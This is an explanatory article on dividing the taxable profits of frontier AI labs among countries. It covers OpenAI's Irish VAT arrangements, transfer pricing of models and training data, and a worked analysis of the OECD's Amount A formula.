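# Dividing frontier AI profits among the countries that supply data, users and computing power

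## How countries tax a foreign AI company today

A frontier AI company, or lab, builds and sells the most capable general AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, as is Alphabet, Google's parent, which is a larger group. Most of these companies are American, but Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the documents for the company's stock market listing. Other countries also supply much of the text on which the models train, many of the people who use them, and some of the data centres whose chips provide computing power, or compute. Countries have long disagreed about how to tax companies that sell to customers in places where they have no physical presence, and the same dispute now extends to which countries may tax AI profits and by what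 rule.

Governments and tax scholars have proposed five broad ways to tax a foreign AI company. Countries could keep the present rules, which favour the places where a company does its work. They could allocate some profit to the countries where its customers are. They could allocate some profit to the countries that supply data, users and computing power. They could treat a multinational group as one company and divide its worldwide profit by a single formula. Or each country could tax the revenue the company earns there instead of its profit.

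### Residence, source and nexus

A company's residence country is where it is legally based for tax purposes, and that country can normally tax the company's profit wherever in the world it is earned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office, so its residence country is the United States.

A source country is any other country that claims tax because income arises there. When both have a right to tax the same profit, the residence country usually gives up part of its tax by exempting the foreign profit or crediting the foreign tax against its own. Suppose a source country taxes $10m of profit at 15% and the residence country's rate is 21%. With a credit, the source country collects $1.5m and the residence country collects the remaining $0.6m. A new taxing right for one country therefore tends to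 reduce another country's revenue as well as the company's after-tax profit.

Most of the argument is about market countries, where the paying customers are. A market country may tax a foreign company's business profit as a source country only if the company has a required link with it, called nexus. Having customers there is not enough by itself. Under most tax treaties, the required link is a permanent establishment, which is either a fixed place of business, such as an office or factory, or a dependent agent, such as a salesperson who regularly concludes contracts for the company.

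The tax scholar Chand, in *Allocation of Taxing Rights in the Digitalized Economy*, traces the rule to a 1923 report in which four economists advised the League of Nations that business income should be taxed by the state where it has its "origin", meaning the place where human work creates the earnings. The question arose again with online shopping. In 2005 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries whose model treaty most others follow, published an advisory group's views on whether a country should get a share of profit merely because it provides the market. A large majority of the group thought not. India, however, preferred to count demand as well as supply.

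### The path of one payment

Suppose a customer in France pays €24 a month for ChatGPT, tax included. France's standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) is 20%, so €4 of the €24 is VAT. VAT is a tax on consumption that the seller adds to the price and passes on to the tax authority. Under the destination principle, it belongs to the country where the consumer is, in this case France.

Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, while residents of the United Kingdom contract with a Delaware company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The Irish company took over this role in February 2024, when OpenAI revised its terms. Business customers elsewhere in the world also contract with the Delaware company, under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*.

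According to its *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024, OpenAI Ireland acts only as an agent in its contracts with customers, so it records revenue on a net basis and does not count the other €20 as its own. Its income comes from its American parent, which reimburses its costs and adds a margin, an arrangement known as cost-plus. The company had an average of 17 staff that year. Its accumulated profit rose by about €405,500, from €36,450 to €441,962. At the end of the year it owed €26,985,176 in VAT, about 66 times that increase, though this was the balance on a single day, not the VAT for the whole year.

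The rest of the balance sheet is consistent with this. Other OpenAI companies owed the Irish company €127.2m, and it owed them €100.9m. The difference, €26.3m, is close to the VAT bill. The Irish company had less than €1m in the bank. The most likely explanation is that the customers' money ends up elsewhere in the group and the Irish company has a claim on roughly what it needs to pay the VAT.

Much of the €20 then leaves the group, and the largest part pays for chips and cloud capacity. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft came to about $17bn in 2025, against revenue of $13.07bn, according to The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026). RTTNews reported that more than $10bn of what OpenAI paid for Microsoft's services went on research and development. These payments reduce OpenAI's taxable profit and become revenue for Microsoft, which in turn pays the makers of the chips and the owners of the buildings. Most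 of the profit on compute therefore goes to other companies, and the countries where they are resident have the first claim to tax it. A country that hosts a data centre can tax the local company that runs it, but if that company works for a fee from its foreign parent, the taxable profit is the margin on the fee. The AI company can have a permanent establishment where the servers stand if it owns and runs the data centre, but normally not if it rents capacity from a cloud provider.

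The group's profit is what is left after wages, compute and other costs. Little of it stays in Ireland, because the Irish company receives only its costs plus a margin. France has even less to tax, because the Irish company sells to French customers from Dublin. Unless it has an office or a dependent agent in France, it has no permanent establishment there and pays no French tax on its profit. If OpenAI opened a French subsidiary to support sales, France could tax only what that subsidiary earned for its support work. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which consumers contract with the American company but the group also has a local subsidiary. That subsidiary made a profit of £4.1m in 2024, according to City AM's *OpenAI*, a newspaper report on its accounts.

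Subscriptions are the simple case, but they made up less than a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and about 47% of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, Eastmoney reported. A French firm that uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud pays an Amazon company, and the user, the paying firm and the partner may each be in a different country. A tax system therefore needs a sourcing rule, which determines where a sale counts as made.

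### Why most of the profit stays with the parent

The Irish company's margin is small because of the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in one group to price their dealings with each other as unrelated companies would. Tax authorities and companies apply it by examining each company's functions, the assets it uses and the risks it bears. They then look for independent firms that do similar work and give the company a similar return.

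A support office's profit is fairly easy to set, because independent firms provide sales support and administration all the time and their margins are on record. If such an office costs €10m a year to run and comparable firms earn 8% on their costs, its profit should be €800,000, whether the customers it looks after spend €100m or €1bn. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, but under a cost-plus contract that growth raises Irish profit only to the extent that the Irish company spends more.

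Tax specialists use the term routine profit for this ordinary return on everyday functions such as distribution. The remaining profit is called residual profit, and under the arm's-length principle it goes mainly to the companies that own the valuable technology and control the risks of developing it. In a frontier AI group, these are usually the American companies, because most of the research and senior decision-making happens in the United States. The residual can also be negative. A parent that guarantees its subsidiaries a margin bears the group's losses, so a foreign support office can report a small, steady profit and pay tax on it while the group as a whole loses billions.

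Finding comparable firms is much harder for the technology itself. Aslam and Shah (2020), in *Tec(h)tonic Shifts*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, point out that intellectual property is easy to move between countries and hard to value, because there are often no comparable transactions between unrelated companies. They add that many people now think users help to create the value of digital services, which the present rules do not take into account, and that remote selling weakens the permanent establishment test because a company can have an economic presence in a country without a physical one. The legal scholars Christians and Magalhães, in *Why Data Giants Don’t Pay Enough Tax*, describe the same gap, noting that a company can reach millions of consumers in a place where it has few or no employees or physical assets. Governments disagree about whether this gap is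 a fault. In a June 2020 letter to European finance ministers, which Christians and Magalhães cite, the US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin counted physical presence and the arm's-length principle among the most fundamental principles of international taxation.

People who use a service without paying are in an even weaker position. OpenAI's terms for European consumers allow it to use what people type to develop and improve its services, although users can opt out of having their input used to train models. OpenAI may also use their feedback without compensation. Because no money changes hands, there is no price to compare with an arm's-length price and no income for the user's country to tax. Aslam and Shah write that the existing framework does not recognise user participation as a source of taxable value. The same is true of text that a company collects from the public web without paying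 for it.

### Taxing profit and taxing revenue

The two taxes in the French example work differently. Corporate income tax falls on profit, which is revenue minus costs, so a company that makes a loss owes none for that year. VAT depends on the price of the sale, and sellers collect it even when they make a loss. A foreign seller is liable for VAT if it has customers in the country, even without a permanent establishment there. Nigeria's VAT law, for example, requires foreign providers of digital services to collect the tax from Nigerian users (Pulse Nigeria, 2025), much as local businesses have long had to do. OpenAI began adding the 7.5% tax to all its paid services there on 1 November 2025, according to Nairametrics' *ChatGPT users in Nigeria to pay more* (2025). On a monthly subscription of ₦31,500, or about $20, the tax is roughly ₦2,360.

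The Nigerian subscriber paid that extra amount, and OpenAI's pre-tax price did not change. The company collects VAT, but the tax is meant to fall on the consumer, so a market country that raises substantial VAT can still complain that it gets nothing from the company's profit.

Some countries also tax the company's revenue. A digital services tax (DST) applies to the revenue that large companies earn from specified digital services in a country. A withholding tax is deducted by the payer from a payment going abroad, so a local firm that owes a foreign supplier $100 might send $90 to the supplier and $10 to its own government. Both are easier to calculate than a tax on profit because nobody has to work out the company's costs. But they take a larger share of profit from companies with lower margins, and companies with no profit still have to pay them. A 3% tax on revenue takes 15% of the profit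 of a company that earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales, and 60% of the profit of one that earns 5 cents.

### Dividing one profit by formula

Unitary taxation is the alternative to pricing every dealing inside a multinational group. Countries treat the group as one company, add up its worldwide profit, and use a formula to divide the total among themselves, which is called apportionment. The formula traditionally uses sales, payroll and property, known as its factors, and reformers have proposed adding users and data. OpenAI's cost-plus contract with its Irish subsidiary would not affect the result, because payments within the group cancel out in the total.

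The general formula is a weighted sum. For a country *c*,

share of profit(*c*) = *w*₁ × *f*₁(*c*) + *w*₂ × *f*₂(*c*) + … + *w*ₙ × *f*ₙ(*c*)

where *f*₁(*c*) is the country's share of the first factor, *w*₁ is the weight of that factor, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. The country's taxable profit is this share multiplied by the group's total profit, and the country then applies whatever tax rate it likes. Take a group that works in only two countries. The first has 30% of the sales and 10% of the payroll, and each factor counts for half. Its share is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, and the second country's share is the other 80%.

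The shares add up to 100% only if every country uses the same factors, the same weights and the same way of measuring them. Suppose the first country counts only sales and the second only payroll. They claim 30% and 90%, and the group pays tax on 120% of its profit. If they reversed their choices, they would claim 10% and 70%, and a fifth of the profit would escape tax. Each country has an interest in giving more weight to the factor where its share is largest, so agreeing on the weights is a political problem as much as a technical one.

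A hybrid of the two methods applies the arm's-length principle to routine profit and apportions only the residual. Amount A, part of a plan the OECD has negotiated, is such a hybrid for the largest multinational groups.

### A model company

These rules are easier to compare using an imaginary company, because many frontier AI companies have little or no profit to divide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17bn. The imaginary company has worldwide revenue of $100bn and profit of $20bn, and it operates in four countries, each named for its role. The figures are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and make the countries' interests easy to tell apart.

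| Share of the company's worldwide total (%) | Home | Market | Host | Populous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Payroll | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Data centres | 55 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Users | 15 | 25 | 5 | 55 |
| Training text | 50 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The company is resident in Home, where most of its engineers work. Market buys the most, $45bn a year, and has some of the company's staff. Host has over a third of the data centres but few employees, since a finished data centre needs few people to run it. Populous has more than half of the users, most of whom pay nothing, and supplies a fifth of the training text.

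Under the present rules, Home has the main claim on the residual profit. Market can tax the routine profit from the local staff's work, and Host can tax a routine return on the data centres if the company or one of its subsidiaries runs them. Populous buys $10bn of the company's services a year and can collect VAT on those sales. It cannot tax the company's profit, because the company has no staff, office or data centre there and therefore no permanent establishment.

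## The case for keeping the present rules

The present rules let a frontier AI company's residence country tax most of its profit, and their supporters think this is right. Engineers design the model, investors pay for chips and salaries before anyone knows whether it will sell, and the company takes the loss if it does not. Foreign customers get a service they think is worth the price, and their governments collect VAT on it.

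Ordinary exporters face the same rule. A French winemaker that ships to American shops and has no office or agent in the United States pays tax on its profit only in France. If France could tax part of OpenAI's profit because OpenAI has French customers, the United States could tax part of the winemaker's profit on the same grounds. A country that wanted customer-based taxation for AI companies but not for its own exporters would have to justify the difference.

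Labs spend heavily before they earn a profit. American law generally lets a company deduct past losses from later profit, so the US Treasury bears part of those losses. A market country that taxed a successful lab without allowing for its past losses would share in the profits but not the losses.

Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Need to Reboot* that countries pay for the infrastructure, workforce and legal system that make new technology possible, and would have less reason and less money to do so if the tax on the results went elsewhere. The four authors work for KPMG, which advises multinational companies on their taxes, though they write that the views are their own. Their reasoning also applies in part to other countries, because a lab's foreign sales depend on phone networks and on courts that enforce contracts, and a foreign data centre depends on the local electricity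 grid. The argument does not show how much of the profit each country's spending made possible.

### How the residual reaches the developers

The arm's-length principle turns this view into a division of profit. For an intangible asset such as a trained model, the relevant activities under the OECD's guidelines are development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation (DEMPE). At a lab, development includes designing and training the model, enhancement includes training better versions, and maintenance includes finding and fixing faults. Protection includes keeping secret the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Exploitation means earning money from the model, mostly by selling access.

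Legal ownership of the model is not enough to earn the residual profit, David Sites of the accounting firm Grant Thornton said in a webcast reported by Shaw in *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say*. A company also needs evidence of who funded, controlled and carried out the development. Mupela, Altıntaş and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Pricing 2026*, draw a similar lesson from European court cases, in which judges looked for skilled staff, strategic decisions and oversight of risk, and repeatedly disregarded contracts that did not match what the companies did.

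Tax authorities also ask who controls the risks. Plowgian and colleagues apply this test to a data centre that one group company runs for another. They cite a McKinsey estimate that a large data centre creates more than 50 lasting jobs, in areas such as site management, maintenance and engineering, and they regard most of this work as routine. Headquarters usually decides whether to build the centre and how much capacity to install, so it bears the risk of not finding customers. The group can also move work to other sites if one goes down.

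Under the present rules, the company that runs the data centre earns only a routine return on its costs, as a support office does. At 8%, a data centre that costs $1bn a year earns $80m, and one full of expensive AI chips that costs $3bn earns $240m. The remaining profit goes to the company that developed the model and controlled the main risks. Nobody has to value the model, which is a large practical advantage when no comparable model is for sale.

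Cheap electricity does not change the result much, according to Plowgian and colleagues. The owner of a well-placed site may capture the saving by charging more for the land. Plowgian and colleagues assign any remaining benefit to headquarters, which can choose among countries competing for the investment, while the local company has to accept the return on offer. That allocation depends on bargaining power, so a country with spare grid capacity that few others could match would have a better claim to part of the saving.

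Suppose the model company's routine returns are $1.2bn in Market and $0.8bn in Host. Home then taxes the remaining $18bn of the $20bn profit, or 90%. Market taxes 6% of the profit although it provides 45% of the sales, and Populous taxes nothing. If profit doubled to $40bn and the local work stayed the same, Home would tax $38bn and the other countries would tax no more than before. If the company instead lost $5bn, Market and Host would still tax their $2bn, and Home would be left with a loss of $7bn.

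This assumes that the residual stays in Home, which critics doubt. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy asks where AI production takes place, and warns that companies can use fictitious prices for data and algorithms to move profit to low-tax countries. In *Taxation and AI* (2025), he expects governments to respond by cutting their tax rates. Apple is the best-known precedent for such profit shifting. According to *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy*, an opinion piece in DT Next, Apple's Irish subsidiaries paid as little as 0.005% tax on its European profits, and the European Union ordered the company to pay Ireland €13bn in back taxes.

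Supporters of the present rules reply that governments have since closed many of these gaps. Baker McKenzie's *An Updated Look at the UK DST* (2026), a law firm's criticism of Britain's digital services tax, argues that the OECD-led reforms against profit shifting and changes in American tax law have seriously weakened the case for such taxes. The court cases on DEMPE support part of this reply, because they make it harder to shift profit by placing a patent or a model in a company with no staff. But these reforms move profit back towards the places where developers and managers work, which helps Home against a tax haven but does little for Market or Populous.

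### Pricing training data inside a group

Transfer pricing can also reward a company for supplying data. Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli (2026), in *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing*, consider a European subsidiary that owns data about its users, such as their searches, purchases and locations, and an American parent that wants to train a model on the data. All three are partners at Mayer Brown, a law firm that represents major corporations and financial institutions, according to the profile beside the online version (Mayer Brown 2026).

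Their analysis first classifies the transaction and then prices it. The class may depend on whether the parent receives a copy of the data. American regulations treat remote access to another company's computers or digital content as a cloud transaction, which always counts as a service. If the parent trains its model on the subsidiary's servers and never takes a copy, it is probably buying a service. If the subsidiary sends a copy, the rules for digital content probably do not apply, because they cover copyright material and user data usually has no copyright. General tax principles would then treat a secret dataset as an intangible asset that the subsidiary sells or licenses. One could also argue that the parent has received only a copy, with no rights in the underlying dataset, so the rules for tangible goods would apply.

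Training makes this distinction harder to draw. It changes the model's weights even when the data never leaves Europe, so a tax authority could argue that the parent has in effect downloaded the data for its own use.

Pastore and colleagues expect data classed as an intangible asset rather than a service to attract a higher price or closer scrutiny, although in theory its value is the same either way. American rules let companies charge for some routine services at cost, for example where comparable firms have a median markup of 7% or less, but it is debatable whether much training data would qualify. The US tax authority can revise the price of an intangible asset later if it proves more profitable than expected. A 2025 memo from the authority's lawyers appeared to allow this even when nobody could have foreseen the extra profit. Countries that follow the OECD's guidelines may take a similar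 approach to intangibles that are hard to value. In this example, Europe would have the stronger reason to use such a rule, because a higher price would give it more profit to tax.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the subsidiary spends $50m a year collecting and cleaning the data. If it sells this work as a service at a 7% markup, its profit is $3.5m. If it licenses the data for 1% of the revenue of a model that earns $10bn, it receives $100m and its profit is $50m, about 14 times as much. Its profit can therefore depend heavily on whether the arrangement is classified as a service or a licence.

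Data is also hard to price. Many models can train on the same data without using it up, which suggests a low price, but its value may rise as more users interpret and process it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation may also stop the data from leaving Europe, in which case the model would have to learn from it on the subsidiary's servers. That looks more like a service, so the regulation could reduce the profit that Europe taxes on the data. Companies can limit the uncertainty by asking both tax authorities to agree on the classification and price beforehand, in a bilateral advance pricing agreement.

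Supporters of the present rules can cite this example as evidence that a country can earn something from data without waiting for a new taxing right. But the benefit goes to the country where the subsidiary is resident, which may not be where the users live. European consumers of ChatGPT contract with OpenAI's Irish company, so if that company owned their data and charged the parent for it, the extra profit would arise in Ireland even when the user was French. Populous would not benefit, because it has no subsidiary to receive a payment.

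### How AI sales fit the existing categories

Plowgian and colleagues argue that selling access to an AI model is much like selling other software online. The customer sends a request, the model runs on someone else's computers, and the customer receives the output. Under most tax treaties the payment is then business profit, which a source country can tax only if the seller has a permanent establishment there.

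Some governments would prefer to call the payment a royalty. A royalty is a payment for know-how or for the right to use something such as a copyright, patent or secret formula, and many treaties let the source country charge withholding tax on it. Australia's tax office has said it is looking at withholding tax on transactions with cloud providers. Plowgian and colleagues call the argument that the payment is for know-how "unfounded". A ChatGPT subscriber never receives the weights and learns nothing about how the model works. Even a business that pays to adjust a model with its own data can normally use the adjusted version only on the provider's servers.

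The present rules are less clear about payments between companies in the AI industry. A lab may give a cloud provider a copy of its model's weights, and the provider then sells access under its own contracts. A tax authority could regard the weights as a secret formula or know-how. The provider could reply that it runs the file without being able to read anything useful from it, much as a shop runs accounting software. Under a treaty that allowed a 10% tax on royalties, a foreign provider's country would collect $10m on a $100m payment to a lab if the payment counted as a royalty, and nothing otherwise.

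The legal part of this argument is strong because it follows the OECD's own commentary on software and cloud services. The policy part is weaker. Plowgian and colleagues say they do not answer whether the present allocation of taxing rights is fair, but they conclude that its results make sense because tax follows investment and productive activity. That conclusion assumes that users and customers are not part of the productive activity, which other countries dispute. *Will robots pay tax*, a discussion hosted by their firm, KPMG, similarly concluded that AI may intensify the old questions about taxing digital businesses without fundamentally changing them. If so, the questions that countries never settled about those businesses also apply to AI.

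### Evidence first, and no special tax on AI

Rebecca Burch, the Treasury official who leads the American delegation at the OECD, said in May 2026 that a new tax system for digital companies must be "evidence-based" and return to first principles, such as giving companies certainty and preventing double taxation. She also warned against rushing into solutions that go nowhere, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New Digital-Tax Plan Will Take Time to Create, Treasury Says* (2026). Under the US approach, countries that want new taxing rights would first have to show what is wrong with the existing ones.

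A month later Burch argued that AI should stay out of the OECD talks because negotiators would never finish defining the problem, as Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reported. The problem is hard to define. Plowgian and colleagues mention that the tractor maker John Deere sells equipment that uses AI to recognise weeds, and that the retailer Walmart sells its supply-chain software to other companies. Negotiators writing a rule for "AI companies" would have to decide whether it covered each of them.

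Andrew Leahey (2026), a columnist for Bloomberg Tax, thinks the demand for evidence misses the point. He writes in *Week in Insights* that nobody lacked evidence of American technology companies' presence in foreign markets, and that the dispute was about whether Washington would accept other countries' claims on their profits. Evidence is useful for measuring how much profit companies shift to tax havens, or how often two countries tax the same income, but it cannot establish whether having customers or users entitles a country to a share. Waiting also disadvantages market countries, since the present division continues in the meantime.

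In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (2026), Shafik Hebous, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and Alexander Klemm oppose taxes aimed at AI, arguing that they risk inefficiency and that people ultimately bear the burden, whatever the law taxes. A company can pass the cost on through higher prices or lower wages, or its shareholders can bear it. Hebous and Klemm would instead capture digital-era rents, address cross-border problems and protect equity without stifling innovation.

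A rent is profit above the return investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose investors put $100bn into a lab and would have accepted 10% a year. If the lab earns $20bn in a year, half of that is rent, and in principle a tax on that half would not have stopped them from investing. In practice the required return is hard to know, because investors in a risky industry count on large profits from the winners to cover their losses on the rest. An earlier IMF report similarly advised against taxing investment in AI and suggested taxes on excess profits and higher taxes on income from capital, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*.

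This is an argument against singling out AI, but it does not require keeping the present division of profits between countries. Most of a lab's rent is residual profit, which the present rules give to Home, but countries could agree to let any other country tax that rent.

### When an AI system takes the decisions

The title of Fausto Geremia's cover article in Tax Notes International (2026), *Taxing AI: Where the Framework Holds and Where It Breaks*, suggests that other specialists are less confident that the rules can cope. The rules might fail because transfer pricing gives importance to where people make decisions. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) point out in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* that the rules do not expressly require a human to decide. But the rules do assume that someone identifiable decides, in a place that a tax authority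 can find.

Suppose the model company uses an AI system to set prices for business customers and to choose how much computing power to rent. Engineers in Home built the system, a manager in Market supervises it, and it runs on servers in Host. Home could say that its engineers control the risk because they set the system's goals. Market could say that the manager controls it because the manager can overrule the system, and Host could say that control lies where the computation happens. Each answer would send part of the residual to a different country.

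Plowgian and colleagues reply to a related proposal, under which an AI agent would create a permanent establishment wherever it operates. They say that an AI system is not a person under the OECD's model treaty and so cannot be a dependent agent. They add that a model does not create a fixed place of business if its owner neither owns nor leases the server it runs on. Their reply addresses nexus but not the difficulty in Collier and van Elzelingen's argument, which is how to divide the residual between countries that already have nexus.

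For now, companies have to work out for themselves much of how transfer pricing applies to AI. Stelloh and Madiba note in *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era* that traditional tools, particularly DEMPE, were built around human-led activities. Shaw reports that neither American nor OECD guidance directly covers transactions between AI systems, which makes a company's own records of who controls those systems' decisions important.

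Those records could also be used to move profit. Home taxes $18bn of the model company's profit largely because the company's researchers and senior managers work there, and thousands of researchers are expensive to relocate. If AI systems did most of the research and a few dozen people supervised them, the company could move those people to a low-tax country and argue that control of the risks had moved with them. Home could tax the transfer of existing models, but it might lose the right to tax much of the profit from later ones.

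## The case for the customers' country: Pillar One's Amount A

A lab gains little by rearranging its business if a tax depends on where its customers live. It can move its patents, head office and even its researchers to another country, but its customers stay where they are. This is a practical reason to tax some profit in the market country, and it would become stronger if AI systems took over the work that now ties a lab's profit to a large staff in one place.

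The market country also contributes to the profit, because sales there depend on its customers, networks and courts. In its 2020 blueprint for Amount A, the OECD pointed to companies' ability to take an active and sustained part in a country's economic life. In *Taxing Multinational Enterprises*, the economist Richter (2022) argues that a company can earn taxable profit abroad only if both countries cooperate on market access, commercial law and tax rules, so they should divide the gain as partners would. Richter proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each partner its average contribution to the joint result. In the simplest case, where two countries would each earn nothing without the other's agreement, each gets half.

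This argument supports giving the market country a share, but it does not establish how large that share should be. Richter concedes that there is no reliable arm's-length price for public services that many companies can use at once. The argument also applies to every exporter, including the French winemaker. Amount A would cover exporters in general too, but only those that are very large and profitable.

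### Which companies Amount A covers

Amount A is the main part of Pillar One, the first half of a plan that 137 countries and territories joined in October 2021. The second half is a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profit. The OECD published detailed rules for Amount A in October 2023 in a draft treaty, the *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. The treaty never took effect, and US Treasury officials called Pillar One "dead" in February 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Insights* (2026). Its rules still show how a tax based on where customers are could work.

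Amount A covers a group only if its worldwide revenue exceeds €20bn and its pre-tax profit exceeds 10% of that revenue. The member countries would review the treaty seven years after it came into force, and the revenue threshold would fall to €10bn unless they judged the treaty unsuccessful.

The 2020 blueprint instead covered consumer-facing businesses and automated digital services, which included cloud computing. *Progressive Formulary Apportionment* (Kane and Kern, 2021) explains that the United States then proposed covering the largest and most profitable companies in every industry. The 2023 draft follows that approach, so nobody has to decide what counts as an AI company, the difficulty Burch raised in objecting to including AI in the new talks. However, Amount A does not isolate AI profit. For a group such as Alphabet, the calculation would include profit from search advertising and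 everything else it sells. If a group fails the tests but publishes separate figures for a division that passes them, Amount A can apply to that division alone.

The draft excludes oil, gas and mining, regulated financial services, defence sales and some businesses that operate mainly within one country. The defence exclusion could matter to labs, because revenue and profit from a special model built for an intelligence agency would not count in the formula. The agency's ordinary chatbot subscriptions probably would.

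A further test keeps out companies that have only one good year. If a group was outside Amount A in both of the previous two years, its margin must also have been above 10% in at least two of the previous four years, and its combined profit over the latest five years must be more than 10% of its combined revenue. For a group too young to have four earlier years, only the combined margin counts, measured over the years it has existed. A lab that starts with heavy losses could therefore stay outside Amount A for some time after its annual margin passes 10%.

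| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (€bn) | 5 | 13 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| Profit (€bn) | −5 | −8 | −5 | 9 | 20 | 33 |

The lab passes the two basic tests in year 4, with a 15% margin, but its total profit since it started is still negative. In year 5 its margin is 20%, but it had exceeded 10% in only one of the previous four years. It enters Amount A in year 6, when its combined margin over five years reaches about 14%.

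The revenue threshold has no such smoothing. Amount A reallocates no profit from a group with revenue of €19.9bn and a 30% margin. If the group's revenue rises to €20.1bn at the same margin, about €1bn of its profit becomes taxable in market countries.

### The formula and the model company

For a group that passes the tests, the calculation has two steps:

Amount A profit = 25% × (worldwide profit − 10% × worldwide revenue)

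country's part = Amount A profit × (revenue from the country ÷ worldwide revenue)

The model company has profit of $20bn on revenue of $100bn. Amount A is 25% of the profit above 10% of revenue, which here is 25% of $10bn, or $2.5bn. The four countries divide this by their shares of sales. Home provides 40% of sales and gets $1bn, Market gets $1.125bn, Host $0.125bn and Populous $0.25bn. Some country has to give up its claim to tax this $2.5bn, or the company would pay tax on it twice. The table assumes that Home gives up its claim, and leaves out an adjustment for profit that a market country already taxes.

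| Taxable profit ($bn) | Present rules | Amount A received | Relief given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 18.0 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 16.5 |
| Market | 1.2 | 1.125 | 0 | 2.325 |
| Host | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Populous | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Market's share of profit rises from 6% to about 12%, though it provides 45% of sales. Home keeps more than four-fifths of the profit. If profit doubled to $40bn on the same revenue, Amount A would triple to $7.5bn, because all the additional profit would be above the 10% line. Market would then tax $4.575bn, compared with $1.2bn under the present rules. If profit fell to $10bn or less, there would be no Amount A.

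Supporters of the present rules object that market countries would share a lab's successes but not its losses. Amount A partly addresses this by letting a company deduct unused losses from earlier years before it applies the formula. The losses can be no more than ten years old and cannot date from more than three years before the treaty took effect. If the model company had $6bn of such losses, the profit in the formula would be $14bn. Amount A would fall from $2.5bn to $1bn, and Market's part from $1.125bn to $450m.

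A country qualifies for a share of Amount A if the group's revenue there is at least €1m a year, or €250,000 if the country's economy is smaller than €40bn. For Amount A only, this test replaces the requirement that the group have a permanent establishment in the country. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so if a dollar is worth about a euro, some 4,200 subscribers would be enough, or just over 1,000 in a small economy.

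### Profit that the market country already taxes

A lab's subsidiary in a market country may already earn more than a routine return. Amount A would then give the country a second claim on residual profit, so the draft includes a deduction called the marketing and distribution profits safe harbour. The deduction applies only if the group's local profit is at least €50m.

The first step is to set aside an ordinary return on the local business. This is the higher of 3% of local sales and a set return on the company's local payroll and depreciation (the yearly cost of wear on its equipment and buildings). The country's Amount A then falls by a percentage of any profit above that return, normally 35%, or 25% in poorer countries. The percentage rises to 90% where the company has few staff and little equipment for the size of its sales.

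Suppose the model company has $25bn of depreciation and $15bn of payroll, spread among the countries like its data centres and staff. In Market, 3% of sales is $1.35bn, which is more than the local profit of $1.2bn, so the safe harbour does not reduce Market's Amount A. If Market's local profit were $2.35bn, $1bn of it would be above the ordinary return. Market has few staff and data centres for its sales, so the 90% rate would apply, and its Amount A would fall from $1.125bn to $225m. The safe harbour would also cancel Home's $1bn of Amount A, since Home already taxes much more profit than that. But Home would then have to give relief for only $1.5bn, so it would still end up with $16.5bn.

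The calculation also counts some withholding taxes that the country charges on payments to the group. A formula converts these taxes into an equivalent amount of profit, which can reduce the country's Amount A. Brazil, Colombia and India recorded objections to this rule in the draft. For a country that taxes foreign suppliers mainly by withholding, Amount A could partly replace its existing taxing right.

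### Which country gives up the profit

Under the draft, which countries give relief from double taxation depends on the ratio of the group's profit in each country to its payroll and depreciation there. A high ratio suggests that the profit comes from patents and other intangible assets, and countries with the highest ratios give relief first. On the same invented figures, the ratio is about 70% in Home, 25% in Market and 8% in Host, and Home gives all the relief.

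Under the ranking, a tax haven would give relief before Home. If the company had placed $10bn of its profit in a haven where it had only $500m of payroll and depreciation, the ratio there would be 2,000%, 40 times the group average, and the haven would give all the relief. Amount A would move profit from the haven to the market countries and leave Home's share almost unchanged. For a lab whose researchers and profit are both in the United States, the United States would bear the cost.

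Market countries cannot impose that cost without Home's agreement. If the country that should give relief has not joined the treaty but has an ordinary tax treaty with Market, Market must reduce its Amount A in proportion. During the first two years, Market must do this even without an ordinary treaty.

### Where an AI sale counts as made

The formula divides profit among countries in proportion to revenue, so the result depends on the sourcing rules, which determine the country each sale is assigned to. A company must first look for a reliable indicator of where the customer is, such as a billing address. If it has taken reasonable steps and found none, it can use an allocation key, which spreads the revenue among countries according to a statistic such as gross domestic product (GDP).

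A chatbot subscription is the easiest case. Revenue from most online services counts in the country where the customer uses them. For ordinary customers, the billing address, user profile and phone number's country code indicate which country that is. When the French subscriber pays €24 for ChatGPT, the €20 left after VAT counts as French revenue, even though the contract is with an Irish company. Using the chatbot on holiday in Spain would not change this.

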